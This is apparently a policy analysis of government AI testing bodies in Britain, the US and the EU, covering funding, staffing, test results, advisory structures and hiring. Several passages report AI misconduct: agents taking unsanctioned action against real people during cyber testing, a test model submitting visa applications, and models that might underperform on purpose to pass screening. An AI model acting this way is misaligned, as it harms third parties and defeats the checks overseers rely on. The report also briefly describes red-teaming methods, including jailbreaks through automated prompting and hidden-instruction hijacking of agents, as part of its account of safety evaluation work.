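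The New York Times article also mentions £360 million in government funding for the British institute. This is presumably a multi-year total rather than an annual budget, since it equals about five and a half years of funding at the current rate.

The British lead is larger in money than in people. Some of the extra money goes on things other than salaries, such as the more than £15 million in grants that the institute can award to outside researchers. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which probably don't appear in its £66 million. A British official told LBC in September (*PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*) that the UK had the best-funded institute of this kind in the world. That is clearly true against the US centre, but nobody can check it against the AI Office without a European budget figure.

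Congress may narrow the gap a little. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill that would write the US centre into law and give it $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. According to FedScoop, he proposed an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Two people familiar with the talks gave Transformer a different reason, which is that a procedural rule stops the bill from authorising more than the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling of $20 million.

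### How the British institute grew

UK AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce in the summer of 2023. By early September, about 11 weeks in, it had an advisory board that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had hired professors from Oxford and Cambridge, and had agreed four research partnerships, according to its progress reports. By the end of October it had recruited leaders from OpenAI and Humane Intelligence, a testing organisation, and tripled the capacity of its research team. The larger intake of researchers came after these senior appointments. Well-known senior staff probably made the jobs more attractive to junior researchers, though the progress reports don't contain enough information to separate that effect from those of the money and the access to models.

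In November 2023 the UK government made the taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government described the four-month-old group as the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had chaired the taskforce, stayed on as chair.

Between October 2023 and February 2024 the institute brought in 23 new researchers and began testing models before their release. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff and had announced an office in San Francisco, partly to hire people who would not move to London. It reached 100 technical staff in about the spring of 2026, a net gain of roughly three a month over two years. That is fast for a government research body but slower than the companies it tests.

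The institute's remit and name changed in February 2025. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change. That is hard to reconcile with the new team, but it is a fair description of the rest of the institute's work.

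### Three ways to organise the work

UK AISI has most of its expertise in-house. Its research teams are organised by question. Some study how people could misuse models for cyber attacks or for chemical and biological weapons. Others study whether safeguards hold, whether models behave as intended, how people could supervise a model that does not, and how far a model could act on its own or manipulate its users. A societal resilience team studies the effects of AI adoption in critical sectors. The researchers work alongside policy, strategy and operations teams, many of whose staff come from the prime minister's office, the security services and start-ups.

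Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, lead the institute with a chair, a chief scientist and a research director. Jade Leung, who was chief technology officer from 2024, became vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). This structure lets the institute work quickly, because a virologist who finds something odd can talk to an engineer and a policy adviser on the same day, but the institute has to recruit and keep nearly every kind of specialist itself.

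The US centre is closer to a hub. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) described a taskforce that the centre chairs, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its other members were the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The centre runs the tests. The other agencies supply experts on weapons, intelligence and biology, and receive the findings for their own work. The centre also has research agreements with organisations outside government, such as RAND, a policy research institute, and SecureBio, which works on biosecurity. Agreements with frontier developers give its testers access to models before and after release and waive the usual terms of service, so the testers can attack a model without breaking a contract.

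A count of slightly over 20 people therefore understates the expertise the US government can bring to a test. But adding the other agencies' experts to the total would be a mistake, because they have other jobs and the centre does not control their time. They are least likely to be available in a crisis, when their own agencies also need them.

The EU AI Office is organised as a regulator with a technical unit, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps it. Since August 2026 the office has been able to require developers to provide information and, where necessary, access to a model, so it relies less on their voluntary cooperation than the UK team does.

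Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have also formed such institutes, according to the New York Times article. Ranking them by size would be guesswork without comparable official figures for staff and budgets.

### Published tests and credited flaws

UK AISI has by far the fullest public record. Narayan (2025) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that it had tested over 30 models in about two years, as of October 2025. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published that December, used those tests to show how fast models' abilities were changing. The main results, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, were that models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and that the length of some cyber tasks models could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Measuring trends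 like these requires the same team to run comparable tests for years, which is a good argument for permanent staff.

The institute can also work quickly. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the US with access for safety testing, and it published findings six days later. Later in the year it compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. On cyber tasks, two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A forecaster needs to know this gap when officials consider delaying a closed model.

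The institute has also published results that embarrass it. Its August disclosure about agents that acted without authorisation included how often this happened. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that the institute had run the same challenge 122 times on several models, and that in 10 of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations online. Most of these agents were Mythos 5.

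The US centre's work leans towards evaluation methods and foreign models. NIST listed evaluations of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and research on how agents cheat in tests. The centre also built a replica of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of invented files, and used it to test whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent. Another of its tools searches for attacks automatically by trying many, keeping the most effective and testing variations of them. It measures a model's security by the effort needed to break it, which is harder to game than a fixed list of known attacks. The centre's guidance for other evaluators included drafts on automated testing and papers on statistics and on monitoring models after release.

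System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests, allow a more direct comparison of UK AISI and CAISI. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had. This is the best public evidence that the larger team finds more, but it covers only two cards, and the American agreements provide for sharing results confidentially. Anthropic says US testers helped probe Fable 5's safeguards, and they may have found flaws that the company fixed without crediting them.

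UK AISI has also produced Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US. They argue that the institute should do more work of this kind because it stays useful even if developers stop sharing new models.

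The natural way to measure the EU AI Office is by its enforcement, meaning what it has requested, investigated and forced companies to change. It has had its full powers only since August 2026, which is too recent for a fair comparison.

### Have the findings changed anything?

There is good evidence that government testing leads to small changes in AI models. The New York Times watched British testers get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax by sending it thousands of automated prompts after it had refused. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix the problems it finds and then report back. The models that reach the public are therefore probably somewhat harder to misuse than they would have been without the testing.

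There is no clear public case of a British finding that stopped or delayed a release, but one could exist, because companies rarely explain why they postpone a launch. The American record is more discouraging. The American centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the Commerce Department's order took it offline, and the centre's head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that the decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president and that the evaluations had little influence on it.

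UK AISI has also had influence through a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. In late November 2026 it told him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but stressed that this was highly uncertain. Burnham read out the conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a plan to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

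The letter alone does not account for all of this. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and a cyber-attack that he linked to AI had just forced the work and pensions ministry's services offline. But few 100-person research bodies can put their view to a head of government and have it used in public, as the institute did.

### Why output is a weak measure

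A team can only report on the models it can access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic left the British institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the first time it had done so with any of its models. In the same period, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The White House request later that month interrupted access for 17 days. A count of British evaluations for that autumn would therefore dip for reasons unrelated to the quality of the staff.

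Much of the teams' other work is secret. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had tested the latest models from four named companies. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government gives no "running commentary" on models under test. There are decent reasons for this, since a detailed account of a jailbreak helps attackers, and companies share more with a discreet tester. But it also means that outsiders can't tell whether a team that publishes nothing is idle or busy. In June 2026 the US administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, so a drop in American output after that date reflects a political decision.

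The totals also count different things. Britain's is over 30 models, while the US centre's is more than 40 evaluations, and one model can go through several. Neither total measures how thorough the tests were. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) covered a British briefing that said cyber results depend on how much computing power testers give the model, because an agent that can make more attempts gets further. Two teams could therefore test the same model correctly and report very different levels of danger, with the lower level coming from the team that used less computing power.

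Britain's record of responding to elected representatives is less impressive. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting it had requested in July, for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when members would be away. This might reflect overstretch or just poor scheduling, and a count of evaluations would not show it.

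A better test would be what officials would have got wrong without the team. Nobody outside government can currently judge that properly. A ministry could start by recording, for each major release, what the testers advised, when, and what happened next, then publish the record after a year or two.

### How many evaluators does a government need?

Workload is a better guide than output to how many people a team needs. The number of full-time evaluators needed is the number of model releases a year, times the number of risk areas, times the person-weeks each area takes per release, divided by the weeks one person works in a year.

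Suppose developers release 20 models a year that deserve testing, and the team tests each for four risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attack, loss of control, and weak safeguards. If testing one model for one risk takes 12 person-weeks, for example four people for three weeks, a year's testing takes 20 × 4 × 12 = 960 person-weeks. Each evaluator works 44 weeks a year after leave and training, so the team needs 960 ÷ 44, or about 22 evaluators.

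These inputs are assumptions, and the answer is very sensitive to some of them.

| Change to the assumptions | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| 10 releases a year | 11 |
| 40 releases a year | 44 |
| 3 risk areas | 16 |
| 6 risk areas | 33 |
| 6 person-weeks per area | 11 |
| 24 person-weeks per area | 44 |
| 40 working weeks | 24 |
| Evaluators spend 60% of their time on releases | 36 |
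| 10 releases, 3 areas, 6 person-weeks | 4 |
| 40 releases, 6 areas, 24 person-weeks | 131 |

The number of working weeks hardly affects the estimate. The number of releases is the easiest input to check. Britain tested 30 models in about two years, or at least 15 a year, which would need 16 evaluators if the other assumptions stay the same. The person-weeks needed per area are the most uncertain input, and they depend partly on how thorough the team chooses to be. Automation should reduce them, but testing agents adds to them, because someone has to read long records of what the agent did and the most informative cyber tests take a lot of work. The 60% row is probably more realistic than the first one, since evaluators who only test releases have no time to update their tests, which will soon be outdated.

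A team sized for the average workload can also be short of staff when releases overlap. A release that needs 48 person-weeks of testing within a three-week window occupies 16 people. A team of 22 evaluators can handle that comfortably, but two overlapping releases need 32. If 20 releases fell at random through the year, each with a three-week window, two or more would be under test at once about a third of the time. The true share is probably higher because companies tend to respond to each other's launches with their own. A team that must never miss a window needs at least 32 evaluators, or colleagues who can leave their research for a few weeks to help.

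This count leaves out engineers, security staff, researchers who develop new methods, policy advisers and managers. Assuming two of them for every evaluator, which is a guess, a team with 22 evaluators would have 66 people. UK AISI has well over that number, and it also does a good deal of research unrelated to any particular release.

The US centre is far below it. If half of a staff of 20 were evaluators, they would have 440 person-weeks a year. That would cover nine releases at full depth, or all 20 releases at five and a half person-weeks per area. As a compromise, they could screen every model for two person-weeks per area, which would take 160 person-weeks, and spend the remaining 280 on the seven that look most worrying. Most small teams should probably work this way. The screen is the weak point, because a short test is likely to miss a model that needs many attempts to succeed or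 one that underperforms on purpose.

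## Advisers and risk managers at the centre of government

When a short test does show that a model is dangerous, the testers rarely have the power to act on the result, so it has to reach someone who does. In Washington, the formal route runs from the tester to the centre's director, then to the head of NIST, the commerce secretary and the White House. Brussels has a similar route, from the AI safety unit up to a commissioner. Anyone along the way can hold back a finding or drop the qualification that made it useful. Suppose a caveat such as "only with the safeguards removed" has an 80% chance of surviving each hand-over. Its chance of surviving four is about 41%. Governments create posts that skip some of the steps so that less information is lost.

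Whoever holds such a post also has to choose what to pass on, because a prime minister who received an alarming note about each of 20 model releases a year would soon stop reading the notes.

### A personal adviser to the head of government

Britain has had the most direct link between the people who test AI models and the head of government. In July 2026 Jade Leung was both chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer, so she could brief the prime minister directly on tests she had helped to run. AISI says she previously led the governance team at OpenAI.

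A prime minister can choose a personal adviser without an open competition or a vote in Parliament, and can dismiss one just as easily. The adviser has no legal power to demand anything from a company, but can ask for papers and briefings inside government. Officials tend to answer quickly because they know the prime minister will hear about it if they don't.

Transformer links these close personal ties to UK AISI's apparent influence across government, and contrasts that influence with the US centre's isolation. The link is plausible, but UK AISI also has more money and staff than the US centre, and the backing of the prime minister's office, so it's hard to say how much the double role contributed.

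The double role also has a drawback. An adviser who helps to lead the institute has reason to trust its results and defend its budget, so if the testers miss something, the prime minister's main source on AI may be badly placed to notice. A separate adviser would be more independent but would know less about the testers' latest findings.

The design also depends heavily on who holds the job. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former "AI czar", still had influence with the president in June 2026, and Transformer associates him with the more industry-friendly side of the administration's arguments. A personal adviser gives the leader the adviser's own view, which may draw little on what government testers found.

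### A scientific adviser inside a regulator

The EU AI Office has a lead scientific adviser, whose job is to keep the office's work on general-purpose AI scientifically sound, above all its testing. The European Commission, which was slow to fill the post, appoints the adviser as a member of its staff. It lists the adviser alongside the office's six units and an adviser on international affairs, so the post is outside the unit that tests models.

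The Commission can order a company to hand over information, though the adviser cannot. An adviser who thinks a developer's safety report is weak can press colleagues to request the underlying data or run their own evaluation. That influence may be more useful than access to a head of government who has no powers over developers. The adviser's scrutiny also makes a case more likely to survive in court, because someone has looked for flaws in the science before the company's lawyers do.

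The role's weakness is its distance from the most senior decision-makers. The adviser speaks to the people who enforce the AI Act, but a decision to confront a large American company would probably involve commissioners who must also consider trade and diplomacy. A Commission employee who loses that argument can't easily take it to the press. No one person can be an expert in virology, hacking and chip efficiency, so the adviser also needs to be good at recognising whose judgement to trust.

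### Panels of outside experts

The AI Act adds a scientific panel of up to 60 experts alongside the adviser. The Commission selects them for their knowledge of AI and requires them to be independent of companies that provide AI models. Member states have their own body, the AI Board, and industry has seats on a separate Advisory Forum.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the Act if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. It can also send one if it thinks a model belongs in the Act's highest-risk class, which brings extra duties for the provider. The alert must name the provider's contact point and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission then informs the AI Board and may demand documents or evaluate the model.

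The Commission may act on an alert but does not have to. Even so, ignoring a reasoned warning from dozens of scientists would be awkward, especially if the model later caused harm. Officials who already wanted to act could also use the warning to justify an investigation.

The panel's harder problem is getting evidence, because it needs reasons to suspect a risk and the best evidence is usually inside the company. The Act partly deals with this by letting the panel make a substantiated request for the Commission to seek information from a provider. A part-time panel will still be slower than a full-time testing team, and the independence rule excludes many of the people who know the newest models best. I expect the panel to be most useful for problems that build slowly, such as a whole class of safeguards that no longer works.

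UK AISI has a looser arrangement, an advisory board whose members it describes as national security and machine-learning leaders, such as Bengio. The institute's public description of the board mentions no right to see company data or to issue a formal warning. Members can help by telling the institute's leaders that a research programme is misguided, but they depend on those leaders to tell them what is going on.

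### A task force of senior officials

The American team is made up mostly of serving senior officials. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which uses his preferred name for AI, on 4 October 2026. It followed the White House accord, a voluntary pledge by AI executives on internal controls and outside auditors. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice-chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, as is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former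 secretary of state, take part from outside government.

Trump picked the group's leaders without a competition, and the group answers to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It therefore has until 12 February 2027 to give Trump a report on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. It has commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton said Sacks would lead a risk study, presumably the same one.

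CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes three committees. Michael's committee handles reporting and response, and is meant to design a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Kupor's covers critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's covers law enforcement. Clayton also co-leads a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

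The Force has no new legal power to make a company answer. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate late notification of incidents. But according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the White House account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules. The charter reportedly proposes only to examine whether notification should become a legal duty.

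Members of Clayton's group bring the powers of their own agencies. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. The Justice Department has set up its own task force as its main point of contact with the group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The main advantage of this design is that the people who must carry out the group's decisions take part in making them.

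They are less well equipped to judge a test result. According to profiles in Mint, all four leaders have law degrees and made their careers in law, finance, technology business or venture capital. Clayton also studied engineering as an undergraduate. None has been a machine-learning researcher. The members named in the press include nobody from CAISSI, although the centre reports informally to the White House. The Force will probably take much longer to understand the technical basis of a warning than its politics.

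The Force's short life is another problem. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials met six signatories of the accord on 3 December, which agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Force expires 12 days after that second deadline, so unless Trump extends it, another office will have to check whether the controls work.

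Congress gave a comparable group at the Pentagon a firmer legal basis. The *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* required the defense secretary to establish a committee on advanced AI by April 2026, with the deputy secretary and the services' deputy chiefs among its members. Because the law requires the committee, a president can't quietly let it lapse, though busy officials may still miss its meetings.

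### Who owns the risk

Advisers tell a leader what might happen. Risk management settles whose job it is to do something about it.

The owner of a risk is the official who must keep it at a tolerable level and answer for the result. Owners tend to believe their plans are working, so someone else should challenge them, and an auditor should check both the owner and the challenger. The "three lines of defence" model, common in banking and adopted in British government guidance, separates these three jobs. Here is how it might apply to an AI model that helps novices make a pathogen.

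| Line | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| First | The owner, such as a senior official in the department that leads on AI | Commissions tests, negotiates safeguards with developers, pays for other protections |
| Second | A risk team outside the owner's chain of command | Asks why the risk rating has not changed since the last model, and what happens if a developer refuses to help |
| Third | Auditors independent of both | Check later whether the owner kept the plan's promises and whether the risk team noticed any failures |

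UK AISI doesn't fully match any one row. It supplies evidence that all three lines can use, but it can't own the risk because it has no power to compel developers to act. This is probably a good thing, because testers who owned the risk would have a reason to report that it was under control.

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of threats to the country. The 2023 edition listed AI as a chronic risk, a continuing problem that gradually weakens the economy or society. AI therefore didn't get the likelihood and impact scores or the worst-case scenario for planning that the register gives acute risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks out of the register and into a separate analysis. The register's entries for cyber-attacks and epidemics would still cover AI-assisted ones, but different departments are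 responsible for these emergencies, and none is responsible for assessing whether AI has made all of them more likely at once.

The science department led on AI until its break-up, so ownership of the AI risk has had to move. The Cabinet Office, which compiles the register, now also houses UK AISI. If it also owns the AI risk, one ministry will supply the evidence, manage the risk and check its own work. Burnham's new Cabinet committee can settle disputes between departments, but a committee is a poor owner because each member can assume another is dealing with the problem.

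### The case for a chief risk officer

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, argued in *Future Proof* (2021) for a government chief risk officer, like those in banks and insurers. The officer would lead the second line, challenging departments' assessments, looking for risks that nobody is responsible for, and telling ministers when a plan is inadequate. A House of Lords committee made a similar recommendation later that year. The government instead kept departments in charge of their own risks and created a head of resilience within the Cabinet Office.

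There is a reasonable case for leaving risk management to departments, which know their subjects and control the budgets. A powerful officer at the centre might also encourage them to treat risk as somebody else's job. Banking partly supports this worry. In 2013 Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines of defence had blurred responsibility in many banks and given them false comfort. Risk officers in those banks often lacked the status to stop a profitable business.

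Supporters can reply that this is a reason to give the officer more authority, such as a right to see the prime minister and report to Parliament. That would help, but an officer who regularly embarrasses ministers in public may stop hearing about problems in private. The objection that one generalist could not judge frontier AI seems weaker, because the officer could ask UK AISI for the evidence and would mostly need to recognise when a department had not answered the question.

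The proposal looks worthwhile for AI in particular. The risk crosses several departments, and ministers who want AI investment have a reason to prefer reassuring news. There is little evidence from other governments on whether such an officer prevents disasters, so Britain would have to treat the post as an experiment.

### The June 2026 decisions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The export-control dispute between the US government and Anthropic is a good test of these designs because the decision was urgent, technical and high-stakes.

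On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on early access to frontier models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), released the same day, said the government should work with innovators instead of stifling them, and that AI's security risks needed coordinated action with companies. Ten days later, the Commerce Department notified Anthropic that its two newest models were subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

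The warning reached officials informally. An Amazon researcher reported a jailbreak in Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the report on, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week. Anthropic's post in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* said the order covered foreign nationals inside the US as well as abroad, including the company's own employees.

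Transformer, citing Politico, lists the officials who weighed in when the White House first responded: Cairncross, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, his undersecretary for industry and security, and three White House aides. None was from CAISI, although it had recently tested the model. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access, while Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for more industry-friendly terms.

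The government's brief public explanation cited national security authorities for the restriction. On 26 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that safeguards were now good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns. According to Gokkoyun (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick said his staff had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He did not explain in his statement what the analysis had found or which safeguards had changed.

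Officials had reasonable grounds for what they did. A major technology company had warned them about a model just released to the public, and a mistaken restriction would be easier to reverse than a successful cyber-attack. The early-access scheme was voluntary, so they used a legal power they already had.

Reddie objects partly to that choice of power. Export controls are meant for things that cross borders, but Anthropic's model weights stayed in the US and foreigners used the models over the internet, so it is unclear what counts as an export. And if older public models were just as exposed, as Anthropic maintained, restricting two new ones would have done little to stop an attacker.

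CAISI was in a good position to check that claim, but its evaluation isn't public and may have supported the restriction. The evidence that the evaluation had little influence comes mainly from Transformer, whose account relies partly on anonymous sources and other outlets' reporting. Fall's meetings may well have influenced the terms on which the models returned. Political officials probably made the first decision with little involvement from CAISI, and technical work probably mattered more once they were looking for a way to reverse it.

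A technically competent personal adviser would probably have helped most, because the first decision took only days and the key question, whether other models could already do this, was simple enough to put to a president. A scientific adviser in the Commerce Department could have insisted on an answer before the letter went out, but might have lost the argument to people with better access to the White House. An outside panel would have struggled to meet in time, though it could have reviewed the evidence over the following two weeks.

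The Super Intelligence Force would have brought together several of the same people, including Bessent, Cairncross and Sacks, who all appear in accounts of both. Michael's reporting system would at least have given Amazon a proper place to send its warning, but it would not have guaranteed that anyone reproduced the jailbreak before acting on the warning.

A small procedural rule, modelled on one in Britain, might do more than another committee. When a British minister wants to spend money in a way that the department's top official considers improper or poor value, the official can ask for a written direction, and the minister then takes responsibility for the decision. An AI version would require the testing centre to put its finding in writing before the government restricts or clears a model, and any official who overrules the finding to sign a statement of reasons. The documents could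 stay classified for as long as necessary. In June 2026, CAISI could perhaps have written up its finding in a day, since it had apparently already tested the model.

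## How candidates are selected and appointed

A rule like that only helps if the testing centre employs someone who can write the finding, and a government can take months to appoint that person. AI companies hire much faster. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) gives one week as their normal time from application to onboarding for the people UK AISI wants. The Commission, which regulates recruitment to the British civil service, cites no source for the figure. One week sounds more like a company recruiting a researcher it already knows than ordinary recruitment. But even if a company took four weeks, a government that took four months would still be much slower.

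### Where governments lose specialists

Hiring an official takes six steps: defining the post, getting approval for it, advertising it, assessing the applicants, making an offer, and onboarding the new official.

Problems with selection often start with the job description. A manager has to fit the post into a grade, and higher government grades tend to go to people who manage staff or budgets, so an excellent engineer who does neither can end up in a junior grade. Managers also ask for qualities their colleagues already have. DSIT's *Strategy Lead AI Security Institute* advert asked for a "deep understanding of how Whitehall works", which is reasonable for someone who will deal with other departments all day but would be a poor test of a scientist. In its annual report for 2024–25, the Civil Service Commission (2025) said the serious breaches its auditors had found across departments included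 criteria that disadvantage outsiders.

Finance and personnel officials then have to agree that the money exists and that nobody already on the staff could do the job. Applicants can't see this happening, so a researcher who has had a good conversation with the team may hear nothing for weeks and conclude that the team has lost interest.

An advert on a government jobs site mostly reaches people who are already looking for government jobs, and a short application window excludes people who become available after it closes. UK AISI addressed the timing problem by leaving adverts open. DSIT accepted applications for the fixed-term posts in its *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) notice from June to mid-December.

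Assessment can reject good candidates by mistake, or take so long that they withdraw. Some of those who pass turn down the offer because of the pay, and those who accept can still change their minds while waiting for vetting.

When hiring is slow, the best candidates are the most likely to drop out. Suppose a candidate has a 5% chance each week of accepting another job. The chance that this person is still available is 95% after one week, about 51% after 13 weeks and about 26% after 26 weeks. For a stronger candidate with a 10% weekly chance, the figures are 90%, about 25% and about 6%. These percentages are invented, but the pattern should hold wherever stronger candidates get more offers. A government that hires slowly therefore chooses from a weaker group than the one that applied, and it may not notice, because its records will show only that some candidates withdrew.

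### Britain's class approvals

In Britain, section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to select civil servants on merit, after fair and open competition. Section 12 lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the exemption allows the civil service to join a government employment scheme. The Commission's *Exceptions* page lists ten permitted categories, including temporary appointments, secondments (loans of staff from another employer) and highly specialist skills.

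Departments can make most of the junior exceptions themselves, for up to two years. They need the regulator's approval in advance if the post is at or above Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service, which usually means a director, or if the salary reaches the minimum for that band. The salary rule seems to have been the difficulty for UK AISI. A software engineer who manages nobody can earn as much as a director, so the institute would have had to make a separate case to the regulator for each such hire.

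UK AISI took the problem to the regulator in 2024, and the two piloted a class approval. This gives a department a set number of exceptions for a defined kind of post before anyone knows who will fill it. The science department's business case was that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that its posts needed AI skills the government did not have.

In return, the institute accepted limits on the types of role it could fill this way and on how it recruited. Candidates had to go through several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute also had to report regularly to the regulator, which publishes the more senior or better-paid appointments. The pilot covered only a few people at first, and the regulator raised that number as the institute's reporting improved.

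The regulator then extended the approach to other organisations. It issued ten class approvals in 2024–25. Under one, the Ministry of Defence can take Australians on secondment for up to five years to learn how to build and run nuclear-powered submarines. Under another, the Central Digital and Data Office borrowed digital specialists from outside employers.

There is no complete public count of UK AISI's appointments by exception. The best partial count is in the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025). It names 15 people whose appointments the institute reported between April and October 2025, including the heads of testing and alignment, a chief information security officer, and several software and research engineers. That is a lot for a body that had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring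 struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The true total is higher, because the list leaves out everyone below Pay Band 2 and people whose names the Commission withheld. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request gives figures for the whole science department, which made 13 appointments by exception in July 2024 and three in August. DSIT said many of the recent ones were technical staff for the institute.

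For comparison, the Civil Service Commission considered 442 exceptions across the civil service between January and November 2025, 176 of them at or above Pay Band 2, according to its *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (2025).

All 15 of the institute's appointees have temporary appointments of 24 months. The other 18 people on the list, who include lawyers at the competition authority and professors at the Foreign Office, are secondees. Somewhat surprisingly, the institute did not use the category for highly specialist skills, although that category accounted for only five of the 461 requests that the regulator considered in 2024–25. The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) explains that temporary appointments are for urgent or short-term needs and do not require unusual skills. That suits the institute's argument about speed,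 but the first people on the list will reach the 24-month limit in about April 2027. To keep them, the institute will need the regulator to approve either an extension or a merit-based process for making them permanent.

The regulator and Jade Leung of UK AISI both describe the scheme as a success, but both helped to design it. In its account, the regulator does not say how many days the institute now takes to hire someone. The institute's fast growth is consistent with quicker hiring, but its money and access to models would also have attracted people.

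### Tests that resemble the work

Applicants for technical posts at the UK's AI Security Institute send a CV and a short written statement. According to the institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, they then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, one of them with the institute's leaders. An institute that wanted to match an offer made within a week would have to fit these three to six stages into a few days.

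Policy and operations candidates are interviewed but do not usually take the skills tests, although some give a presentation or do a task at home. The institute does not expect answers in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result), which is common in British government interviews and puts people who have not practised it at a disadvantage. But the policy posts keep more of the ordinary hiring process. According to the strategy lead advert, for instance, the panel would assess candidates against standard civil service "behaviours" such as "Seeing the Big Picture".

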